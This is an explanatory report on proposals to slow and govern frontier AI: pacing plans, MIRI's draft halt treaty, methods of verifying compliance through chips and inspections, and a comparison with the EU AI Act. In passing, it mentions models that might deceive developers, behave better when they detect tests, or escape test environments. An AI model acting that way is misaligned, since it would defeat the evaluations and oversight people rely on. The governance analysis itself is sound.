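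Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. The second step is legally difficult because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. This could make the third step harder, since China would have to cooperate with countries trying to hold back its AI industry.

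Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal but understood it differently. He thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not stop a model from helping to build its successor inside the company, which was one of Amodei's two main concerns.

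Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September and warned of AI's dangers. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio explained how developers could lose control of a model. The Council has not adopted a rule on frontier AI since then. It can make decisions that bind all UN members, and it can order sanctions, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto a decision, as can Russia, France and the UK.

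### Waiting periods and the aviation model

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the appeal into principles for legislation. The principles are meant for national law, but an international agreement could require every member to pass similar laws. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Independent evaluators would have lasting access. A public authority could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or if its safeguards were too weak for its capabilities.

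The most unusual principle is a waiting period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an authority could extend the delay. Researchers would use the time to study the new model.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. Three models would take 360 days without waits, and 540 days, or 50% longer, with a 90-day wait after each of the first two. If AI help cut the building time to 30 days per model, the same waits would triple the total from 90 days to 270. A fixed wait therefore slows development proportionally more when AI improves itself faster. In practice, the effect would be smaller because the developer could keep working with an older model during the wait.

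Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. It has also delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027 and says it may delay it further if its safeguards are not ready.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks the risks are severe, finds the plan too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a 90-day study of a model might only confirm that nobody knows how to make its successor safe. The power to extend the wait would then matter more than its normal length.

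Amodei had already recommended the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's accompanying proposal, under which qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal would apply only to companies that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

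In aviation, a national authority has to certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets common standards and audits the national authorities, not the aircraft. Other countries usually accept the original certificate after doing their own checks. This arrangement would suit AI in some ways, because a country could join without building a large testing agency.

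The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to what tests can prove. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and calculate how much stress it will meet in flight, and they have records of many thousands of accidents. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will deceive its developer next year. Foreign models are also harder to keep out of a country, which can refuse to let an aircraft land, because people can often reach them over the internet.

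Aviation also shows the risk of an authority relying too heavily on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration left Boeing to do much of the checking of its 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft before the United States did. An AI agreement might therefore need to let each country reject a model that the developer's home authority had approved.

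### Proposals to halt

Amodei considers a halt hard to achieve and undesirable, while others think anything less is reckless. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, were among the first to sign the statement.

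The statement is only a few lines long and names no agency, threshold or penalty. Its two conditions would also be hard to apply. Scientists disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and a government eager to continue could find experts to say it was safe. A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, because a developer could build it before anyone had shown it was close, so a workable ban would need to stop development earlier.

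In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposed a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead under supervision. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

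MIRI's draft agreement would ban training with more than a tenth of the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Act allows models above its threshold but places extra duties on their developers. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens stays below the EU's threshold, but it would need about six times the compute that MIRI's draft allows.

The coalition would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. One H100 can perform roughly a million billion operations a second. At full speed, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and longer in practice because chips rarely run that fast. A group too small to require registration would therefore be unlikely to break the main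 limit before its chips were out of date, though people could still try to combine several small groups in secret.

The draft would also ban research that could bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier, since better training methods could otherwise let developers get around the compute limits. Members could respond to a serious breach with trade restrictions, other sanctions and, as a last resort, force, even if the country responsible was outside the treaty.

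The draft is by far the most complete of the proposals. The halt it describes would require governments to supervise thousands of data centres and forbid some scientists to pursue or publish their ideas. A threat of force against a nuclear-armed country that refused to join might be empty or extremely dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They expect that a disaster or clearer evidence could change this, and governments would then have a text to start from.

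### Should there be an agreement at all?

An international authority that could forbid companies or countries to train AI models would have enormous power over economies and armies. Its officials might favour their own countries, and a government that controlled them could keep the best AI for itself. The coalition MIRI proposes would depend heavily on the United States and China, and most other countries would have little say if those two broke their own rules.

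A few companies and two governments already have much of this power, with even less accountability. An agreement could limit the authority's power by requiring it to publish reasons for its decisions, allow appeals and give smaller countries a vote. Those limits could work for a body that tests models or reviews incidents. They would be less convincing for one that controlled most of the world's advanced chips, because its officials would decide who could build the most valuable technology.

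A slowdown could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI would save five million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill a billion people. A one-year delay would then save lives overall only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Support for a delay therefore depends partly on how much people expect it to reduce that chance.

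Nobody can measure that reduction, so the calculation is inconclusive. But it suggests that the objection is much weaker against shared testing, which might delay a medical use by weeks, than against an indefinite halt. A rule can also leave many useful applications unrestricted. Under MIRI's draft, a hospital could still use existing models to read scans, but it wouldn't get improvements that need larger training runs.

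Other critics suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that protect them from rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. According to CityNews, Aidan Gomez of Cohere called Amodei's request for looser competition rules a red flag. Cohere later signed the Paris Call, which governments and researchers had helped shape.

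A rule's design determines whether it protects the leading companies. Expensive tests for every developer would hurt small companies most, which is why Anthropic's proposal exempts them. A ceiling on capability would hurt the leading companies, since their rivals could catch up while they waited. The most suspect arrangement would be a few American companies agreeing, with no outsiders present, on how quickly each may advance. Amodei's embedded evaluators could detect some abuses of such an agreement, but only if the companies could not choose or dismiss them.

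The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects instead that negotiations waste time. Its head, Matthias Spielkamp, says governments have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. He argues that a global agreement would take years, while governments could enforce existing EU law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments need not wait for a treaty, but existing law would miss some of the cases that worry the treaty's supporters. The EU can't enforce its law where a model never reaches its market, and hacking offences usually require intent.

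Negotiators could also choose the wrong rule and then be unable to change it. The AI Act's compute threshold soon became outdated, but the Commission can amend it without a new law. Countries usually have to ratify changes to a treaty, and any country that benefits from the old text can refuse. A treaty written about chatbots in 2023 might not have covered swarms of AI agents that escape their test environments.

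The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a partial solution. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a large majority vote, which binds every member without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which members must ratify. An AI agreement could similarly let members adjust its compute limits by vote and require ratification for new kinds of prohibition. But governments would have to accept in advance that other countries could tighten the limits on their companies, and none has yet agreed to that for AI.

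## How compliance with an international agreement could be checked

A government that limits its own AI companies would fall behind if a rival secretly ignored the same limit, and it would still face any danger the rival's model poses. *Verification* is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. No working verification system exists for AI, but researchers have been designing one since about 2023 and have tested small parts of it.

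### Why the checks start with chips

Training a frontier model takes data, code and chips. Data and code are very easy to copy, so nobody can count the copies. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons to base rules on them. Large groups of chips can be detected, an owner can keep other people from using them, their output is easy to measure, and very few companies can make them.

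For inspectors, the most useful feature of AI chips is that they depend on a few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could also measure electricity, but it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would be far more intrusive than tracking chips.

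### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice because it often has to wait for data. It then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take it

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds

or about 790 years. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 2,900 chips. The table assumes that each chip needs about one kilowatt, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s.

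| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | Doubtful |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably, unless someone is hiding it |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Almost certainly |

The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. Smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary commercial buildings. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program identified every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

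In 100 days, 10,000 H100 chips can do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but a site too small for them to detect could break a ceiling of 10^25. Breaking the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would take only a few hundred chips. Two other proposals would ban runs above 10^27 and require a licence above 10^25, and their ban would be much easier to check than their licensing rule. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so the number needed for a run of a given size is falling.

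### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task into four parts. Inspectors would need to be confident that:

- the country really did the training and other work that it declared
- that work followed the rules
- its declared data centres did no other large-scale work
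- it has no undeclared data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these four was easiest to get around, so strong checks on three would do little to prevent cheating if the check on the fourth were weak. No single method covers all four well.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
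| Chip registry and location checks | Who owns the chips and where they are | What the chips are doing | Size and location of data centres | Partly ready; older chips are a gap |
| Data-centre inspections | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | The purpose of a computation | Layout, security, other customers' work | Ready once governments agree on access |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether activity matches the declarations | Small amounts of undeclared work | Timing and type of work | Months to years of development |
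| Chip features that record use | Which code, data and models a chip used | Anything on chips without the features | Models and code, if the security fails | Basic versions exist; reliable ones are years away |
| Model evaluation under agreed access | How a model performs in the tests | Whether another, undeclared model exists | The model, and the tests themselves | Tried in a pilot |
| Intelligence gathering | Large hidden sites, signs of a violation | Full details of what a data centre computes | The agencies' own sources | In use for other weapons |
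| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Violations known only to a few loyal people | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Could start quickly |

### Tracking chips

A *chip registry* would list advanced chips with their owners and locations. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would track random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them, and people with only a few chips could be exempt. Governments might be surprisingly willing to share chip locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

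American export controls may provide the first serious trial of location verification. In July 2025 the Trump administration recommended exploring ways to confirm that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) noted that the technology and its cost had yet to be worked out. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The Senate's defence bill includes a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

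*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats export controls on AI chips as a test bed for later international agreements. It rates inspecting data centres by video and comparing a buyer's declared use of chips with its line of business as relatively established methods. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer would be new and more intrusive. The engineering could be reused for a treaty, but China would be very unlikely to accept an unmodified tracking system that the United States had designed to keep chips away from it.

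Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each performed as well as an H100, a million chips could carry out about 345 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at the same time. Most of them probably belong to small firms that don't appear in public data, but an inspector could not assume so.

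### Visits to data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that many of the best technical tools for checking compliance don't exist yet, but that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, check how they are connected and look for signs of tampering.

Inspectors would learn little from looking at the hardware, because a chip training a model to design medicines looks the same as one training a model to attack computers. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that such projects may differ only in their code and data, so inspectors also need records of what the chips did.

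Inspectors could see confidential information at a data centre that also does work for banks, hospitals or an intelligence service. In nuclear arms control, officials of the host country accompany foreign inspectors throughout, and they could do the same at data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment now, so that later inspections are less threatening.

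### Power and network traffic

A power meter gives a rough idea of how much computing a data centre is doing. If the declared work should need 50 MW and the site draws 60 MW, the difference needs an explanation. But the measurement would have to be very accurate to rule out a large undeclared training run. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error is equivalent to 5,000 chips, more than enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Baker and colleagues therefore think such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a fair margin of error.

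*Network taps* are devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. They show much more than a power meter does, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating random parts of it on computers they trust and seeing whether they get nearly the same result.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon this equipment could be ready. Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install devices outside the chips within several months with a concentrated effort, because the devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing. They also say using network devices on a large scale requires more research. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They say the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips, and a complete system might need millions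 of devices.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, as a simpler alternative to measuring at each chip or server. The records would be raw evidence for later checks. The paper does not cover how to find undeclared computers.

### Records kept by the chips

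Shavit's 2023 proposal, which much of the later research builds on, would have the chips themselves keep evidence:

1. From time to time, each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer supplies the training record that matches each snapshot.
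4. The two sides check together, on secure computers, that this training would have produced the snapshot.

The developer would first hand over only a *hash* of each record, a short code computed from the record's contents. Altering the record changes its hash, so handing over the hash commits the developer to one version without revealing the contents.

Random sampling makes the scheme practical because inspectors need to check only a small share of the chips. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and used 2,900 of them in a forbidden run. If inspectors check about 100 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 2,900. For the same chance of detecting a run that used only 290 chips, they would need to check about 1,030. These figures assume that every chip's records are accurate and that inspectors have a complete list of chips.

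It is hard to be sure that the records are honest. Many chips can already refuse to start with unapproved basic software, and some can process data that even the computer's owner cannot read, which is called *confidential computing*. But researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips several times, and under a treaty these features would have to withstand attacks by governments. A flaw in the hardware may also be impossible to repair, in which case the chips would have to be replaced. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

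New security features would take several years to design and to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Inspectors would also have trouble confirming that the features did nothing else, because chip designs are closely guarded and a full examination destroys the chip.

Some researchers propose making chips that block prohibited computations. This would enforce the rules as well as check compliance, but whoever controlled what the chips could run could shut down another country's AI industry. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that risk.

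### Testing models without handing them over

Outside evaluators can usually only ask a model questions and read its answers. Developers don't want to reveal the parameters or training data, and evaluators may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

Confidential computing can allow checks without revealing private data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, so each side could learn the result without seeing the other's data. Harack believes that companies and safety institutes could already use the method on a large scale for commercial models. He would not trust it with state secrets, because it was not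 designed to resist a determined attack by a country like the United States or China.

For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together, which nobody has done so far. A developer would commit to its records by handing over short codes much like Shavit's hashes, then bring the full records to the centre for testing, and only the result would leave the building.

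The technology confirms that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, but not that the test was any good. A model may behave better when it detects a test, and a rule such as "scores below 20% on this test" may miss the danger that negotiators had in mind. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that has a similar aim of confirming how developers train their models, what the models can do and whether safety testing was adequate.

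### Spies and insiders

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the inspected country's permission, while every other method on the list depends at least partly on its cooperation. Much of the information they use is fairly ordinary. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for sudden rises in chip imports, large payments to chip makers and unusual electricity use. Agencies can combine these signs with satellite images and human sources.

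A government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its sources, and other countries may suspect it of inventing an accusation. Smaller countries would also have to rely on the great powers for evidence. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

Whistleblowers can reveal information that satellites cannot detect, such as an order to leave a training run out of a declaration. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A violation is difficult to keep secret among that many people, but a government might involve only a small, closely watched group. The number of potential witnesses will also fall if AI takes over more of the research.

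Rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US financial regulator pays them between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 a case against the investment firm Merrill Lynch ended in a $415 million settlement, and three whistleblowers received $83 million. Money is less persuasive to someone whose government might imprison them. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff, so that nobody attracts attention by asking to talk.

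### Why the checks get weaker over time

Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and 3.7 × 10^23 in three. The number of chips needed for a 100-day run would fall from 2,900 to about 320 in two years and about 110 in three, even if the chips didn't improve.

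Negotiators would then have to either keep the limit at 10^25 and permit increasingly capable models, or lower it and make inspectors find ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres would fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would hold up better, because inspectors follow each chip individually, but the cost would rise.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability for ever. They think verification should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before everyone can build something similar. Restrictions on chip production or on some research could give governments more time.

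Limits on training also don't cover the computing power that models use afterwards. Monitoring could cover the use of models on thousands of chips for months, but not small-scale use. Shavit notes that once a forbidden model existed, people could copy it undetected and run it on consumer hardware. He leaves personal computers out of his system because policing them would mean surveillance of ordinary citizens.

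Dispersed hardware makes compliance harder to check. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will eventually be able to train a large model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, small data centres will need checks as well as large ones. But dispersal could make whistleblowing more likely, since more sites usually mean more staff.

Deliberate secrecy is the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. In 100 days, 100,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a determined government might secretly exceed even a ceiling of 10^26. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a secret site would have to use older chips, which would gradually matter less.

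### What arms control suggests

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that governments decide for political reasons how much uncertainty about compliance they can accept, regardless of what monitoring instruments can do. Its example is the negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

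In the 1980s, new ways of checking missiles helped make the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible, and the later START treaties let American inspectors examine Russian missiles at random. Biological weapons are much harder to inspect than missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and have one purpose. The same tank can brew beer, grow vaccines or produce a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system, partly for this reason and partly because of disputes over trade secrets and export controls.

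A large enough AI data centre is as easy to find as a silo, but what happens inside it is as ambiguous as what happens in the tank. War on the Rocks adds that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to accept. Detailed records might show a rival how quickly a country can gather computing power and where its bottlenecks are, and the rival could keep them to analyse years later with better AI. The article therefore proposes a system in which the inspected country can confirm exactly what the other side collected and kept, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a major power.

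Inspectors would often find something suspicious but inconclusive. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. Other nuclear practices could transfer more directly. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms, and inspectors could do the same at data centres. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the agency's tools in this way.

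*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Baker recommends developing inspection methods that protect secrets, and starting with an incomplete system that governments could expand quickly if they decided to. His conclusion applies to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips to train, so it becomes less reassuring as training requires fewer of them.

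### What is possible now and what needs years of work

Harack and colleagues judge that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. Countries could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge about risks, if the country sharing them could tolerate some danger of misuse. They cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but the researchers think they could after five years of serious effort. Even then, inspectors could check AI in weapons only to a limited extent, because few armies would let foreigners examine their software.

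Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence and physical inspections are the methods in the table that governments could start using soonest. Private testing of commercial models could use existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect a determined country could get around the more technical methods until engineers have built them and experts have tried hard to break them.

An agreement on shared testing, such as the Paris Call, needs much less new technology than a limit on training. The pilot has shown one way to test a model that its developer has declared. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be a reasonable first limit to try to enforce, because most violations would need a large site. Enforcing MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require tracking nearly every advanced chip, including those already sold.

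These judgements come mostly from design studies. No government has tested a complete system against another government that was trying to cheat, and the RAND paper has not had formal peer review. Funding has also been limited. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024, research on one of the main types of monitoring device received grants of $4.1 million, enough to buy fewer than 140 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

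Official cooperation is at a much earlier stage. In November 2026 the United States and China were still discussing how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share testing methods, and their planned system for reporting serious incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

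## How the EU's law and the proposed agreements differ

The EU's AI Act regulates products on the European market, while the most ambitious international proposals would regulate the development of models wherever it happens. The EU's AI Office starts with documents about a model that people in Europe can use. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would start by counting chips. The table compares the Act's rules for general-purpose models with three proposals. Its last column uses the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, the most detailed plan for a halt.

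| | AI Act | Leaders' statement, September 2026 | Technology stability board | Treaty to halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | Models on the EU market | Testing and oversight of frontier models | Models due for release; exact scope undecided | Training, chips and some research |
| Trigger | Over 10^25 FLOP, or capabilities that match the most advanced models | Deployment; capability thresholds, not yet defined | Planned release | Over 10^24 FLOP (supervision from 10^22); chips more powerful than 16 H100s |
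| Moment of intervention | Mostly after release, with earlier notification | Before deployment | Before release | Before training |
| Who checks | The developer, then the AI Office | Independent evaluators, possibly a new institution | The board | The coalition of member states |
| Sanction | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the EU market | None | None announced | Trade restrictions, other sanctions and, in the last resort, force |
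| Military use | Systems used only for military purposes are exempt | No specific rule | Not specified | The compute limit applies whatever the purpose |
| Legal status | Binding law in force | Political statement | Proposal; no board exists yet | Draft by private researchers |

The leaders' statement and the board both focus on the period just before people start using a model. According to Hindustan Times, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the institution that the leaders want UN members to explore. However, only governments can create it.

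The EU's choice of trigger reflects the AI Act's legal basis, which is mainly the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its internal market. That power naturally supports a law on what companies may sell in Europe, but it is a weak basis for regulating what they train elsewhere.

The military exemption is slightly narrower than it looks. In Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 2*, which sets the Act's scope, the exemption covers AI *systems* but doesn't mention general-purpose models, so a developer that sold one model to both an army and the public would presumably keep its duties for that model. Part of the legislators' reasoning, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, was that public international law applies to military activities. They in effect left military AI to international rules, but the September statement adds only that countries and companies should develop and use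 AI in line with international law.

### A worked case: the training run

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it only internally for six months, and then releases it worldwide except in the EU. The developer already sells older models in Europe. The new model takes 50 times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk and 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Training it in 100 days would take about 145,000 of the H100 chips from the earlier calculation and 145 MW of power, so the site would be very hard to hide.

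Whether the developer must tell the Commission about the run depends on whether it plans to sell the model in the EU. If it does, it should give notice before training starts, according to the Commission's guidelines. If it has already decided not to, it can argue that Chapter V of the Act does not apply to the model. The law is unsettled for a developer that has not decided. The questions and answers published with the Code of Practice included a promise that the AI Office would clarify the duties that apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation of those duties.

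In any case, the Commission cannot forbid the run. It can request information, and its authority to do so is clearest for the developer's older models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that, under the Code, a developer's report on a model must outline how the developer intends to improve that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office might therefore learn about the new model from a report on an older one.

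The leaders' statement and the Canadian proposal contain no rule for this stage. California's law applies because the training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but it does not require the developer to get permission.

Under MIRI's treaty, the US government would have to stop the run before it began. The chips would already be in a monitored facility, and using them for a run of this size would be a clear breach. If the United States had not joined the treaty, the members could impose sanctions or threaten force against it, though a threat of force against a nuclear power would hardly be credible.

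### Six months inside the company

Six months is a long time to keep a leading model private, though OpenAI did so with GPT-4. In a May 2026 report cited by Pistillo, METR estimated that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of publicly available ones.

This is the stage at which the AI Act is least certain to apply. Pistillo identifies several links to Europe that could bring the developer's internal system under the Act. The clearest is use by employees in an EU office, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Another is use of the system's output in the EU, which the Act covers even if the system is elsewhere. For example, employees in California might use the system to find a better training method, which colleagues in Dublin then apply.

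Both arguments concern the system, but the duties on systemic risk apply to the model inside it. Pistillo links the two through a recital, so a court might reject the link. The developer could also avoid the issue by keeping its European offices out of the project and the results in the United States.

The European Commission has a further argument in its *General FAQ*, which repeats its position on internal processes essential to a product or service for others. If engineers in California relied on the new model to run a chatbot sold in France, the Commission could argue that this was such a process. No court has ruled on the point.

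The developer would probably reply that it was using the model for research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because it covers only models built and used solely for scientific research. The Act distinguishes this from research on products but defines neither. He looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. That law also treats improving a production process in a pilot plant as product development. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a large one that helps design the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that size is an unreliable guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific.

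If the Act does apply, the Commission could demand documents, test the model and fine the developer, which could pay from its European revenue. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market would have no effect, because the model isn't on that market. The developer could also challenge a fine in court, and the six months would end long before a judgment.

The leaders' statement is ambiguous about internal use. It calls for testing before *deployment*, and AI companies often speak of "internal deployment" when their own employees start using a model. If the statement uses the word that way, the tests should come before the six months begin. But the leaders did not define it and may have meant deployment to the public. Canada's minister spoke of evaluating models before they are released, so the board would probably not be involved when internal use begins.

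By this stage MIRI's treaty would have failed to prevent the training. Members could still punish the breach and try to stop people from using the model, but inspectors could not be sure they had found every copy.

### Release everywhere except the EU

A developer that explicitly excludes the EU is largely outside Chapter V for this model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer otherwise keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product for the EU. If the developer has clearly ruled out such use, the guidelines treat the other company as the model's provider. A Brazilian start-up that ignored the restriction could then have to give the AI Office a safety evaluation of a model it can access only over the internet.

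Some uses of the model outside the EU would still fall under the Act's rules for systems. If a recruitment agency in New York used the model to rank applicants for a firm in Madrid, the firm would be using the output in the EU, so high-risk duties would apply from December 2027. These duties would cover matters such as bias and human oversight, but would not require anyone to find out whether the model could help make a pathogen.

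If a criminal in a third country used the model to attack a Spanish hospital, Spain could prosecute the criminal, but the Commission would have little power over the developer. A Commission official has argued that the rules apply when a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. It would be a considerable stretch to extend that argument to a model that a paying customer misuses abroad.

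The leaders' statement clearly covers a public release. Under it, independent evaluators should have tested the model, and governments might meet if the model crossed a capability threshold. But no threshold exists, the United States has not signed, and the developer would face no penalty for skipping the tests. Canada's board would evaluate the model before release, but Canada has not announced what would happen if the board found it unsafe. Releasing the model would make the original breach of MIRI's treaty much harder to contain.

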